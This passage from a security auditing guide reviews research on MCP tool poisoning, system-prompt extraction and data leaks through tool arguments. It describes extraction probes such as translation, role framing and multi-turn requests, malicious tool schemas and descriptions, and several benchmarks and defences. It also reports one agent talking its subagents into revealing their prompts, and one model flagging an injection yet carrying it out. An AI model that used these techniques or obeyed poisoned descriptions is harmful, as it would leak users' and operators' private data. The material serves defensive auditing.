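A hostile server can also affect how the model uses an honest one, because the model reads both servers' descriptions together:

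1. The client merges the tool lists from the ticketing and parcel servers.
2. The description of `track_parcel` tells the model to look up the customer's support history first and include it in the call.
3. A customer asks about a delivery, and the model calls `search_tickets`.
4. The ticketing server checks the retailer's token and correctly returns the tickets.
5. The model copies them into `track_parcel`, and the client sends them to the parcel company.

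The ticketing company's log shows an ordinary search. Its developers couldn't have prevented the leak, because the data left through another company's server.

A simpler variant uses tool names. If the parcel server also offers a tool called `search_tickets`, the model may choose the wrong one and send the customer's search to the parcel company. The client can prevent this by rejecting duplicate names or adding the server's name to each tool's name, though similar names are harder to catch than identical ones.

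| Attack | Hostile server | Client | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Writes an instruction in a description | Passes it on unchecked and sends the resulting call | Treats the description as an order |
| Changed description | Replaces approved text | Accepts the new text without asking | Follows the new text |
| Interference between servers | Writes about another server's tool or copies its name | Mixes the servers' descriptions and lets data move between them | Combines the tools as the attacker wants |

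The client can stop each of these attacks even if the model fails. In the parcel example, it could send the parcel server only an order number and reject any other argument, no matter how persuasive the description is.

### How clients performed in MCPSecBench

MCPSecBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how often such attacks succeed in real products. It supplies malicious servers, a vulnerable client, network attacks and a program that operates each product's interface. Yang and colleagues ran 17 attacks against Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its automatic choice of model. They repeated each attack 15 times and used a language model to judge the outcomes. A run counted as a success if it broke one of their security conditions and as a refusal if the product detected and declined the attack. Runs that failed for technical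 reasons, such as a missing file, went into a third category.

| Surface | Attacks | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 4 (3 outside Cursor) | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| Protocol | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | 7 | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| Host | 4 | 58% | 75% | 82% |

These average success rates hide large differences. Claude Desktop refused every attempt at two of the client attacks. Its 33% comes entirely from a third attack, in which an outdated configuration file made the application stop working. The protocol figure comes from intercepting traffic and redirecting a web address to a local server. Those tests used connections without encryption or authentication, so the figure doesn't describe properly secured remote servers.

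Three of the server attacks match those described above. Tool poisoning succeeded every time on Claude Desktop, Cursor and OpenAI's platform. Changed descriptions succeeded in 93% of runs on Claude Desktop and Cursor and 73% on OpenAI's platform. Tool shadowing varied more, succeeding in 20% of runs on Claude Desktop, 53% on OpenAI's platform and 7% on Cursor. Cursor's rate was low because the product restricted repeated tool calls within a single turn, not because it was better at detecting the attack.

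Yang and colleagues define tool poisoning as an attack in which a compromised tool performs unauthorized actions or returns false output. A tool can do either without any hostile text in its description, in which case the model has no such text to recognize. The 100% result for tool poisoning may therefore be weak evidence of how often models obey poisoned descriptions.

Low success rates can mislead too. Attacks using hostile text in a file never succeeded on OpenAI's platform, but the platform never refused them either. The model tried to carry out the instruction and failed because the file path was wrong. In the test for data theft, the high success rate can mislead. All three products leaked their lists of tools in every run, but the tester's prompt had asked for all available tools.

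Yang and colleagues also added two defences, MCIP-Guardian and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks. On average, MCIP-Guardian protected against 18% of the attacks it was tested on and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks against 29%, so neither is a substitute for fixing the client.

### The comparison of seven clients

Huang and colleagues tested more clients with a narrower set of attacks in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious server, asked it to do an ordinary task, such as adding two numbers, and recorded whether the client followed instructions hidden in the tool's description. "Partial" means the attack ran with some warning or limit.

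| Client | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Deceptive link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
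| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor failed all four tests. In the file test, it read two sensitive files and passed their contents to the tool, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Cline and Cursor ran a remote script when explicitly told to, although they rejected obviously suspicious addresses.

Many of the "safe" results came from the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue were safe in the file test because the model refused. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because their text-only interfaces couldn't hide an address behind a label. Five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only partially. A retailer that built its own client with a weaker model could get very different results from Claude Desktop's.

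Other clients besides Gemini CLI also used models other than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 for Langflow, a second model for Cline and several default models for Cursor. Cursor's missing warnings and hidden arguments are clearly client flaws, but its failure to refuse the attacks could be partly due to the models.

### How much depends on the model

MCPTox, which provided the first large set of results for models, tested 20 of them on about 1,300 malicious cases written around 45 real servers. Huang and colleagues report that the highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and that even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), MCPTox also found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. These results date from 2025 and no longer describe the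 best models.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) combined 18 models with 12 frameworks, which are libraries for building clients, and 45 attack scenarios. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included as a baseline. Earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether a model wrote the tool call that the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools and set up a server to record any canary that an attack stole.

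Attacks succeeded to varying degrees in 2,113 tests, or 22.9%, apparently not counting some invalid runs. In 65% of the successful attacks, the evidence was that the client sent the attacker's tool call. In another 23%, the client contacted the attacker's address, and in 12% the canary arrived there. Theft was therefore confirmed in roughly 256 tests, less than 3% of the total.

Vulnerability rates differed widely between models, with Claude Fable 5 at 0.4% of tests and Amazon Nova Pro at 49.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 tests and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. Because a warning in the model's answer doesn't prove that the attack failed, an auditor also has to check the tool calls.

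None of the 12 frameworks contained an intentional defence against tool poisoning. In nine of them, attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time, a spread small enough to be chance. Two others had features that happened to help. Pydantic AI rejected duplicate tool names, and attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time. AG2 restricted how tools ran, and its rate was 4.6%, which shows that ordinary code can stop many attacks that a model would allow.

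These results count against Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. But a framework is only part of a client. The frameworks seem to leave the defence to the model, while developers of a finished product can add approval screens, permissions and their own instructions.

Shaikh and Montaruli found that adding a filter for descriptions is not enough on its own. Their pattern-matching scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. They also reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five. A retailer that builds its assistant with one of these frameworks should assume it must add the missing checks itself.

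A better model helps more against some attacks than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested malicious tools that web pages offer to AI agents. Attacks that depended on the wording of a tool's description had average success rates of 0% to 59% against three newer models, often lower than against older models. But the newer models called the malicious tool in 94% to 100% of cases when it only had to be present. A model can't detect a hostile tool from its description if the description looks normal, so the client has to decide which servers may offer tools.

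### Secrets and access rules in the system prompt

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used security guidance, tells developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It also says that passwords and keys should be in systems the model can't read, and that ordinary code should decide what each user may do.

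OWASP reasons that a leaked system prompt usually exposes an earlier mistake, such as putting a database password in the prompt or using the prompt to make the model responsible for checking that only administrators change records. Even without a leak, a user might persuade the model to ignore that check. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules from the application's replies, even if they never see the exact text.

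OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of risks in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers tool schemas, retrieved policy documents and anything else in the context that users don't see. The severity of an exposure ranges from informational to critical. The advice is still to assume that attackers can discover everything in the hidden context.

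The opposing case is that a leaked prompt can do harm even when it contains no password. OWASP's own 2025 entry describes a bank's chatbot whose prompt reveals a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000, and it says such rules should stay confidential. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that a prompt isn't a secret. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a prompt that sends customers with a certain tier code to a premium service. An attacker who learns the code might use it to pose as one of those customers. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for Akamai, argues that attackers increasingly study an application's logic, tool schemas and restrictions before they attack, so early detection of probing is critical. Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications and has an interest in this argument,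 but exact rules and tool names plausibly save an attacker time.

Both sides are partly right. A company can have good reasons to keep its prompt private, just as it might with a pricing manual. But in both examples, the serious damage depends on a missing check. The bank's limits should hold even if every customer knows them, and the premium service should use the tier recorded in the customer's account, not what the customer types.

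### When a leak is a vulnerability

An auditor can distinguish a vulnerability from disclosure by assuming that the attacker already has the whole system prompt. If the prompt would let the attacker read data, use a tool or take an action without authorization, there is a vulnerability. If it would only reveal how the assistant works, the leak is disclosure, though the retailer may still want to prevent it for business reasons.

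| Leaked text | What a customer could do with it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about tone and format | Imitate the assistant | Disclosure |
| The $80 limit, which the refund code enforces | Ask for refunds just below $80 | Disclosure with a business cost |
| The $80 limit, which only the model applies | Try to talk the assistant into paying more | Vulnerability, because the refund code lacks a check |
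| Tool names and argument schemas | Write more precise injection attempts | Disclosure, unless it reveals a tool with a missing permission check |
| A working key for the ticketing server | Read tickets without the assistant | Vulnerability, because the key is exposed |
| Another customer's order history | Read private data | Vulnerability, because the client put the data in the wrong context |

The two rows about the $80 limit contain the same leaked sentence. To tell them apart, the tester needs to look at the refund code or, with permission, request a $90 refund in a test account. If the code rejects the request however the model responds, the limit is safe from this attack. If the refund goes through without a manager's approval, the retailer has a vulnerability that would exist even if the assistant had never revealed the number.

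Telling the model more firmly to keep the system prompt secret may reduce disclosure, but it won't revoke a leaked key or add the missing refund check.

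## How is a client probed for its system prompt?

No protocol message returns the client's system prompt, so a tester has to get it through the model. The tester writes to the retailer's assistant as a customer would, then looks for the prompt's text in the chat replies and in the arguments of the client's tool calls to servers. Most research covers only the replies.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

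The refund rules and the customer's question reach the model in the same context. Labels mark which parts came from the developer and which from the user, but Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are only conventions. The model needs the refund rules in its context to apply them, and it can reproduce any text in its context.

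The only barrier inside the model comes from training. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above user messages and user messages above text from tools and documents. This training works best on requests that resemble its examples and can fail on others. Some research also suggests that models judge a passage's source partly by its style, which would help a user who writes like a developer.

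*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts probes by which of two weaknesses in this training they exploit. Some probes take a form that the refusal training didn't cover, such as an unusual format or language. Others exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to keep the prompt private. A probe can do both.

### The probe families

An attacker can ask a client directly for its system prompt, sometimes after claiming that earlier instructions no longer apply. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, cite a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro as early work on this kind of attack. Newer models often refuse, but the request still works if the developer never told the model to keep its prompt private. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt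 and got it immediately. Its subagents, which handle parts of a task, at first refused the same request, but Claude Code persuaded them to reveal their prompts.

A tester can present a request for the system prompt as an ordinary writing task. The tester might ask the model to translate its instructions, simplify them or convert them to a different file format, or might supply an opening and ask the model to complete it. Models rarely have reason to refuse translation and editing work, which these requests resemble. A reply in another language or in an encoding can also get past a filter that looks for the prompt's exact words.

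In role framing, the tester varies who seems to be asking and why, for example by claiming to be a developer fixing a fault or an auditor with a deadline. The model can't check these claims, and helping a developer would often be right. Newer models sometimes recognize the tactic. When Zheng and colleagues cited a transparency standard to Claude Opus 4.5, the model called this framing manipulative but still shared some of its own principles.

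Repetition probes exploit language models' tendency to continue patterns. One kind is a request for everything from the start of the context, and another has the model repeat a template with a gap where the system prompt would go. Nayan and colleagues attribute an attack of this type to an earlier study, RepeatLeakage.

A tester can spread the request over several turns. They may begin with harmless questions about chatbots and gradually move towards the assistant's own instructions, or ask for too much and then settle for a summary. Each message looks reasonable, and the model's earlier answers stay in the context, making further disclosure seem consistent with them. These probes take longer and are harder to repeat exactly, because each message depends on the last reply.

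A program can write or choose the probes. PLeak, from 2024, optimizes a request against a model the attacker controls and then tries it on the target. LeakAgent, from 2025, trains a model to write extraction requests by rewarding those that work. Automated search can find wording a person wouldn't think of, but requests tuned on one model may fail on another.

A tester can start with the scanner garak, which takes known system prompts from two public collections, 50 by default. It gives each prompt to a model and tries to extract it using templates for direct requests, encodings and role-play. Because garak supplies the prompts, it can compare the replies with the original text. It doesn't test the retailer's own prompt, filters and tools, which need a separate test through the finished client.

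### How JustAsk chooses its next probe

JustAsk, the program that Zheng and colleagues built, uses a coding agent to probe other models. It has 28 hand-designed strategies, 14 for a single message and 14 for longer conversations. The strategies don't change during a run, but the program adjusts which one it uses. Before each attempt, it gives every strategy a score:

score = *r* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

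Here *r* is the strategy's success rate so far against this model, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The first term favours strategies that have worked, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. After ten attempts, a strategy that worked in three of five tries scores 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56. One that failed its only try scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the program chooses it next. A run ends after a successful extraction or 20 attempts.

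This rule probably contributed little to the results. About 85% of the models gave a successful answer on the first attempt, before the program had learned anything about them. Such a rule also normally tries every option once before comparing them, and 20 attempts aren't enough to try all 28 strategies.

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 commercially available models in January 2026 and counted all 41 as successes. Models that developers offer only as a service took 4.8 turns on average, those with downloadable weights 2.4, and community-modified versions 1.3. The hardest case, GPT-5.2-Codex, took 11 turns.

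Because the true system prompts were mostly unknown, Zheng and colleagues counted a JustAsk extraction as successful when a model's answers agreed with each other, rather than when they matched the prompt's text. They compared the meaning of answers obtained with the same strategy and with different strategies, averaged the two similarity scores and required at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.85, fewer than half of the models would have passed. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, all from Grok. Another 29% contained specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

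A model could give that kind of answer without having a system prompt, because its training also teaches it how to describe itself. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Callers normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some of the models may have had none to reveal. A consistent answer can also be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

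Two checks against outside evidence went better. The extracted text for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt its developer had published, and the text for one of Claude Code's subagents scored 0.94 against a copy recovered from the software. These cases show that the method can recover a real prompt, but not that it did so for the other models, so "100% success" is a misleading summary of the results.

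### What Nevan found in 363 models

In a project called Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by planting the secret themselves. They gave each model a short system prompt containing a random 16-character code, known as a flag, and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. They counted a capture only if the exact flag appeared in a reply.

The targets were all 363 distinct text models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the probes, and a researcher steered it for part of the campaign. Software between the agent and the targets hid the flag from the agent so that the agent couldn't carry it from one conversation to the next.

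The agent captured the flag from 296 models, or 82%. It failed with 50, and another 17 couldn't be tested, some because they produced only audio. Each model was removed from the queue once the agent had captured the flag from it.

| Stage | Request that first obtained the flag | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared probes | Translate the instructions into French | 116 |
| | Rewrite them in simpler English | 67 |
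| | Label the conversation as if it were a document | 21 |
| | Reason inside a comment that the interface supposedly hides | 18 |
| | Play both attacker and target, repeat the text word for word, or answer a request buried in a very long message | 12 |
| Probes from the literature | Comply with a claimed audit, or agree to small requests first | 2 |
| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | Translate, localize or paraphrase into other languages | 50 |
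| | Change the layout, or save the instructions to a file | 9 |
| Agent steered by the researcher | Answer inside special tags | 1 |

The table doesn't show which probes work best, because the French translation request was tried first, on every model, while later probes were tried only on models that had resisted the earlier ones. Asking for French might work no better than asking for Korean, or even for a plain English paraphrase. But simple requests to rework text were enough to extract the system prompt from most of the catalogue, usually in a single message.

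The 50 models that did not reveal the flag include Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and every GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model in the catalogue. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 all revealed it. In the last stage, roughly 2,700 conversations in different languages, code formats and invented scripts captured the flag only once. The best models have therefore become much harder to probe this way, but a retailer that picks an older or cheaper model may not benefit.

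Zoppi Serpa and colleagues acknowledge that a failed capture doesn't prove a model is safe. They also recorded a partial leak from one of the 50, MiMo v2.6 Pro, but didn't count it because the flag was incomplete. A capture is limited evidence too, because it shows only that one conversation succeeded, and a model might reveal a meaningless code more readily than something labelled as a password.

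Nevan also tested models without a finished client around them, so its results don't predict how often a particular client will leak its prompt. The retailer's client could block replies that contain its refund rules, or it could add tools that provide another way to extract them. Auditors can still use Nevan to choose which requests to try, and its results give them a reason not to assume that "never reveal this" will work.

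### Tool arguments as a second channel

A tool's schema can include arguments the tool doesn't need. If a server's developer adds one whose name refers to the system prompt or the conversation, the model may fill it in with that text from its context. The client then sends the text to the server, without anyone having to ask the assistant for its prompt.

In 2025, the security company HiddenLayer extracted a system prompt from Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through a tool that added two numbers. HiddenLayer gave the tool extra arguments that it didn't use. Depending on an argument's name, the model filled it with the list of tools from all connected servers, the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls, the conversation, its reasoning or the system prompt. The extracted prompt closely matched copies that others had published, so the model probably didn't invent it. However, the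 answers varied between runs, and HiddenLayer didn't report how often the technique worked.

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, measured the same weakness, which they call ToolLeak, in six coding agents. They suggest that a model's refusal training carries over poorly from chat replies to tool arguments, because filling in a form looks like routine work. By their account, a leak requires five conditions:

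1. The private text is in the context when the model writes the call.
2. An untrusted party controls the tool's description or schema.
3. At least one required argument can hold free text.
4. That party can see the arguments.
5. The client doesn't reliably remove private text before sending them.

The last condition is the client's responsibility, and a client can often prevent the third by refusing tools with unnecessary free-text arguments.

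Xie and colleagues first built imitations of the six agents from system prompts that had already leaked. The text ToolLeak recovered had an average similarity to those prompts of 0.89 to 0.96, while no other method they tried averaged above 0.70. They then tested the real products in 25 combinations of agent and model, ran each method ten times and kept its best run. They didn't know the true prompts for these products, so they measured each method's share of the sentences that any method had recovered.

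ToolLeak had the highest share in 18 of the 25 combinations. In five others, four of them with GPT-5, no method recovered anything. Ordinary chat requests did better than ToolLeak in the remaining two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the coding agent Copilot, the best chat request had a share of 0.87, compared with 0.13 for ToolLeak. A tester who tries only one channel can therefore miss a leak through the other.

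Where every chat request fails, ToolLeak scores a perfect 1.00 for recovering any text, whether the whole prompt or a few paragraphs. Xie and colleagues checked the recovered text by hand and found recognizable roles, rules and tool definitions. The study is therefore good evidence that private text leaked, but weaker evidence of how much.

In *ContextLeak* (August 2026), Jia, Wang and colleagues tried to obtain the user's current request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools rather than the system prompt. This data differs for each user, so an attacker can't get it from a private copy of the client, the way Xie and colleagues got system prompts.

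Their tool first had to get the model to choose it, without knowing what the user would ask. Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write suitable names and descriptions. Each candidate earned a reward of 0 if the simulated client ignored the tool. If the client called it, the reward was 1 plus a score for how closely the argument matched the private text. For requests and conversations, half of that score measured the match in length, and the other half was:

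similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (words in the longer text)

If the private text has 20 words and the argument omits three, the similarity is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. The resulting descriptions present the private data as technically necessary instead of telling the model to disclose it.

On the model used for training, clients chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when it was designed to capture the user's request, and the argument they passed to it matched the request almost perfectly. The attack also worked on other models without retraining. With GPT-5.1, clients chose the tool in 71% of cases, and the average similarity was 0.95.

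Jia and colleagues also ran 100 cases on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this time trying to extract the conversation history. Each case offered 20 tools, including the malicious one. Claude Code chose the malicious tool in 22 cases, and the similarity in those cases averaged 0.77. The lower selection rate is encouraging, but a client that chooses the malicious tool in about one case out of five can still expose many conversations.

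| | HiddenLayer | ToolLeak | ContextLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | System prompt, conversation, tool list and more | System prompt and built-in tool definitions | User's request, conversation and tool list |
| Method | Argument names | Argument names and descriptions | Trained tool names and descriptions |
| Products tested | Claude Desktop | Six coding agents | Claude Code, plus simulated clients |
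| Main result | Extraction worked, with no success rate | Highest share in 18 of 25 combinations | 22 of 100 cases on Claude Code |
| Main limitation | One client and one old model | Best of ten runs, with the true prompts unknown | Small test on a real product |

These rates aren't comparable because the tester in ToolLeak could ask for the malicious tool by name, while in ContextLeak the malicious tool had to compete with legitimate ones.

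Xie and colleagues found that newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code no longer put every full tool description into the context at the start. In their tests, attacks that tried to run commands succeeded much less often on these versions than on earlier ones. They did not test ToolLeak on the newer versions. The change may also reduce leaks through descriptions, but an auditor would have to test this.

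### Measuring the leak with a test server

An auditor can use the same technique with a test server that offers a harmless tool and records every argument it receives. Xie and colleagues needed only a local copy of each agent and their own server. For the retailer, the auditor would connect the test server to a staging copy of the assistant that has the live version's system prompt, model and settings but uses invented customers and orders.

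The retailer's developers plant one canary in the system prompt. The auditor puts a second in an earlier customer message and a third in a ticket that the assistant reads through `search_tickets`. Each canary is different, so a leaked one shows which part of the context it came from. The auditor then asks an ordinary question, such as where a parcel is, that requires the test tool, and changes one feature of the tool at a time.

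| Version of the test tool | Acceptable call | What a canary would show |
|---|---|---|
| Order number only | The order number | The model or client adds private text without any prompting |
| An optional free-text argument with a neutral name | Empty, or a short note about the parcel | An ordinary free-text field is enough for a leak |
| An optional argument that refers to private context | Empty | The argument's name draws out the text |
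| The same argument, now required | No call, or a harmless placeholder | The model or client puts completing the form before privacy |
| A neutral argument whose description presents private context as necessary | No private text | The description draws out the text |

The first version is the control, because a clean result for the others is uninformative if the assistant never calls that tool. The second tests for accidental leaks, as in the earlier example, where the model might have written the $80 limit into the "reason" for closing a ticket.

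The auditor should also record each call as the model wrote it, before the client checks it, and compare it with the server's log. If the canary appears in the model's call but not in the log, the client stopped the leak. If it appears in both, either the client has no effective check or a person approved the call. The auditor should then note whether the approval screen showed the whole argument.

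The results should include how often the assistant called the tool and how often a call contained a canary. In *ContextLeak*, Claude Code called the tool 22 times in 100. Reporting only the high similarity within those calls would exaggerate the risk, but the call rate alone doesn't show how much each call gave away. The number of runs also matters, because HiddenLayer got different answers from the same set-up.

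The leak should be reported as a finding against the client, even though the canary ends up in the server's log. A hand-written request to the test tool doesn't reproduce the leak, and the client is the first program that can stop the text from leaving. The model is a contributing cause if another model leaves the field empty.

If the ticketing company's real tool asked for the conversation history without needing it, the auditor should report that as a separate flaw in the server, because a careless schema could collect private data from every retailer. Even a well-meaning operator would then have to protect or delete text it should never have received. Removing the argument would fix this server, but the retailer's client could still disclose the history to another server that asked for it.

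HiddenLayer advises client developers to block tools with unused arguments. This is difficult with a remote server, because the client sees the schema but not the code that uses it. A client can more easily restrict what an argument contains, for example to an order number, as with the parcel server. A free-text reason for closing a ticket is harder to restrict, since a legitimate one may quote the customer. Jia and colleagues likewise note that tools often need some context, and that a strict filter would break useful calls.

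Scanning tool descriptions does not reliably detect malicious tools. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors, including one designed for MCP, and they missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools. The descriptions contained no obvious command for the detectors to find. Xie and colleagues got the same result for ToolLeak with two other detectors.

### Defences against conversational probes

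The easiest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with known system prompts. They compared no protection, a general instruction not to reveal the prompt, and a long instruction that described known types of attack and how to respond. The table shows how close in meaning the extracted text was to the true prompt, so lower numbers mean better protection.

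| Model | No protection | General instruction | Attack descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The general instruction lowered the average score by 6%, and the attack descriptions lowered it by 18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information, because every score stays above 0.5. That may overstate the danger, since methods in the ToolLeak experiments that often produced only fragments or refusals still scored between 0.5 and 0.7, although those experiments used a different similarity measure. The relative improvement is more informative than the remaining score, but it is only a rough estimate because it is based on four models.

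Other defences work outside the prompt. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a filter that reads the user's messages before they reach the model. Its first stage is a classifier that scores each message for signs of extraction. The later stages look for a pattern across a session:

1. AdvGuard links each new message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough.
2. It adds up the similarities within each group of linked messages.
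3. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals.
4. A second classifier examines how the messages in those groups connect, to distinguish an extraction attempt from, say, a user who keeps revising a letter.

AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session if the second classifier finds an attack. These later stages begin only once a group has at least 30 messages.

Nayan and colleagues mixed messages from four attack methods with nine times as many harmless ones. AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack messages, depending on the mix. It also wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the harmless messages, which would mean up to 340 wrongly blocked messages a day for an assistant that receives 10,000 ordinary ones.

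They also let two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, adapt their requests to AdvGuard's refusals, and compared AdvGuard with four other defences. The table gives the range over both attacks and four target models. The first measure is how often the whole prompt appeared in the recovered text, and the second is the overlap in wording between the two, from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Whole prompt recovered | Overlap in wording |
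|---|---|---|
| None | 74–98% | 0.91–0.98 |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 37–95% | 0.68–0.92 |
| Filter that removes the prompt's text from replies | 9–33% | 0.34–0.66 |
| Rewritten prompt that is harder to extract | 1–14% | 0.13–0.61 |
| PromptKeeper, which tests replies and regenerates suspicious ones | 0–3% | 0.12–0.37 |
| AdvGuard | 1–9% | 0.12–0.52 |

AdvGuard's advantage is that it works without access to the system prompt or the replies. The retailer can see both, so it might be better served by PromptKeeper, which had the lower worst case on each measure. But PromptKeeper also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its replies, which not every provider makes available. The target models were GPT-2, Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all much weaker than current ones, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

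Short attacks are a bigger problem for AdvGuard. Most of Nevan's captures took one message, too few to form a group of 30, so only the first stage could have stopped them. In one test, that stage alone caught at least 95% of attack messages with at most 1.2% false alarms. In another, it caught 69% and wrongly flagged between 2% and 18% of the harmless messages. An attacker can also spread messages over several accounts, which Nayan and colleagues excluded from their tests.

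The test messages were all in English. In Nevan, 170 of 300 captures, including four from models released after the main count, involved another language. A retailer considering such a filter should therefore first test it with single-message translation and paraphrase requests in every language its customers use.

AdvGuard reads only what the user types, so it would not detect a leak through tool arguments. To stop that leak, the retailer also has to check outgoing arguments.

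## How is a suspected leak confirmed and measured?

A tester can usually confirm a server leak by replaying one recorded request. If Shop B's token retrieves Shop A's canary ticket once, it will probably do so again, and the ticketing company's developers can reproduce the leak themselves. The replay needs at most a fresh token or state handle.

A leak through a model is harder to confirm. The retailer's assistant may refuse a question many times and then answer it, or it may produce convincing refund rules that nobody wrote. The tester therefore has to show that the leaked text is real and estimate how often the assistant reveals it. OpenAI considers model safety issues poorly suited to its bug bounty because they aren't discrete bugs that someone can fix directly, according to a policy quoted in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang,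 Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

### Scoring a reply against a known prompt

The retailer's developers can make real text easy to recognize by planting a canary, a long random string, in the system prompt. A model is very unlikely to produce the string by chance, so an exact match proves a leak, provided the tester never typed it into the chat. The tester should decode any encoded replies, then search for the string, ignoring case and spacing. A missing canary is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a model that paraphrases the refund rules may leave the string out. In a long prompt, a different canary in each part shows which parts leaked.

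To measure how much of the wording leaked, testers compare sequences of words. A common measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) defines two scores based on the length of that series:

recall = (matching words) / (words in the protected text)

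precision = (matching words) / (words in the reply)

Suppose the system prompt contains the ten-word sentence "Grant refunds of up to $80 without asking a manager." The assistant tells a customer, "I can grant refunds of up to $80 without a manager," which has eleven words. Nine words match in order, so recall is 9/10 = 90% and precision is 9/11 = 82%.

Recall is a better measure of a leak than precision, because a model can include the whole prompt in a long reply, which lowers precision but not recall. *LeakDojo* (2026), a study of systems that fetch documents for a model, uses recall and counts any score above 0.5 as a leak.

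Scanners use simpler versions of the same idea. garak calculates the share of the prompt's four-character sequences that appear in the reply. AgentSeal, a security scanner for AI agents, does the same with five-word sequences. The table shows all three measures for the refund sentence.

| Assistant's reply | Words in order (recall) | Four-character sequences | Five-word sequences | What the customer learns |
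|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can grant refunds of up to $80 without a manager." | 90% | 84% | 50% | The rule |
| "Never grant refunds of up to $80 without asking a manager." | 100% | 100% | 100% | The opposite of the rule |
| "Eighty dollars is the most I can approve myself." | 0% | 0% | 0% | The rule |

The false reply gets a perfect score, while a complete but reworded disclosure gets zero. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example using an instruction to summarize a user's calendar. A version that told the agent to refuse every step scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and a correct version in a different format scored 27.

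Scores also need a baseline. *RAGLeak* (2026) counts a retrieved document as stolen if ROUGE-L exceeds 0.5. By that rule, 43% to 44% of replies to harmless questions about code counted as thefts, though none of the replies about medical or email data did. The retailer's assistant will likewise quote the public refund policy in ordinary conversations, so a tester should score some of those too and look for wording that appears only in the system prompt. Stock phrases are also poor evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which deals with training data, notes that a model readily continues repetitive text whether or not it has seen it before.

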